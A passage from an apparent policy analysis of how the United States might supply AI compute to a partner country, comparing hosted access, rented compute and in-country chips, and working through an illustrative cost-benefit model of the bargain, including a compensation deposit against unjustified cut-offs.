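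Metering would make distillation harder. The supplier could set a generous quota for hospitals and ministries and still notice if one account began collecting millions of answers. The country, however, cannot easily check that it is getting the model it was promised. Anthropic's Fable 5 already passes some requests to a weaker model for safety reasons, and a supplier could quietly do the same to save money. Regular tests by the country's own engineers would catch the worst cases.

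Rented compute is the best compromise for this country. Its engineers could train models in its own languages and keep them, so a cut-off would stop new work but leave them the models they had already built. The provider could increase, reduce or end the rental, and could classify workloads to look for signs that a customer was training a dangerous model. The country's data would be stored on American machines under American law, so the country would probably want to keep its most sensitive records at home.

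Putting the chips in the country itself would solve that problem but create the greatest risk of diffusion. Belfield has proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which discusses the idea, finds that meters and controls inside chips are not yet good enough for regulators or treaty inspectors to rely on. Until they are, an inspector could count the chips in the country's data centre but could not prove what they had computed.

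Any of the four packages could also fail for lack of skilled people. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022. A sensible offer would therefore spend some of the money on training and on jobs in the recipient country.

### The offer in numbers

The country accepts if r × B − C > O, and the United States makes the offer if p × V − d × H − K > 0. The numbers below illustrate the structure of the bargain and are not estimates.

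Suppose the package is worth 100 to the country (B), the commitments cost it 30 (C), and its best alternative is worth 40 (O). The country's cooperation is worth 50 to the United States (V), and there is an 80 per cent chance that the country keeps its word (p). A dangerous diffusion would cost 2,000 (H), and the package costs 10 to provide (K).

| Who decides | Assumption | Calculation | Decision |
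|---|---|---|---|
| Country | r = 0.9 | 90 − 30 = 60, against 40 | Accepts |
| Country | r = 0.6, after a past cut-off | 60 − 30 = 30, against 40 | Refuses |
| United States | d = 0.01 | 40 − 20 − 10 = +10 | Offers |
| United States | d = 0.02 | 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 | Withholds |

The country needs r above 0.7, and the United States needs d below 0.015. If losing the benefit would leave the country 20 worse off than if it had never signed, it would need r above 0.75.

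Now suppose that hosted access has r = 0.6, because Washington has cut it off before, and d = 0.01. Chips on the country's soil have r = 0.9, because Washington can't easily take them back, and d = 0.02. All else equal, the country will accept only the chips and the United States will offer only hosted access. They make no deal, although each side would gain from one of the packages.

A smaller shipment of chips might work. If the benefit, the cost and the added risk all shrink in proportion to the number of chips, while the country's promises and their value to the United States stay the same, the United States gains from any shipment below 80 per cent of the original size, and the country accepts any above about 78 per cent. A deal is possible, but the range is so narrow that a small mistake about d on either side would prevent it.

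In this example, raising d by one percentage point turns a good offer into a bad one, but nobody knows d that precisely. Estimates of chip smuggling to China differ more than tenfold. The harm, H, is just as uncertain. If H were 1,000 instead of 2,000, the United States could accept a d of up to 0.03, and both packages would be worth offering.

### Paying for a cut-off

The United States could also improve the hosted offer. With r at 0.6, the country would accept if the United States raised B above about 117, or asked for less and brought C below 20. A larger package would mean more risk for the supplier as well as a larger subsidy. If the cost and the added risk rise in proportion to the benefit, increasing B to 117 cuts the American gain from 10 to about 5. Washington therefore bears part of the loss from the earlier cut-off.

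A cheaper answer is to promise compensation. The United States could deposit money with a neutral body, which would pay the country if Washington cut off access without a proven breach. With r at 0.6, the country would accept if the payment were worth more than 25. A payment of exactly 25 would make the deal worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 25 − 30 = 40, the break-even point.

Suppose Washington knows that the real chance of an unjustified cut-off is 10 per cent, not the 40 per cent the country fears. The deposit would then cost it about 2.5 on average and leave a gain of about 7.5, which is better than enlarging the package. If the real chance were 40 per cent, the deposit would cost about 10 on average and wipe out the gain. The country could therefore learn something about Washington's intentions from its willingness to put up the money.

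The scheme needs someone to rule on breaches. It would work best with promises whose breach is clear to both sides, such as promises to admit inspectors and declare large data centres. A promise to use AI "responsibly" would lead to the same kind of dispute as India's promise to use its reactor for peaceful purposes.

The government would have to provide the money itself, because a company cannot guarantee that the Commerce Department will not interfere with its service. Even then, a payment of 25 would not stop a government that believed it was preventing a harm of 2,000. The payment would mainly discourage cut-offs based on weak evidence, like the one in June 2026.
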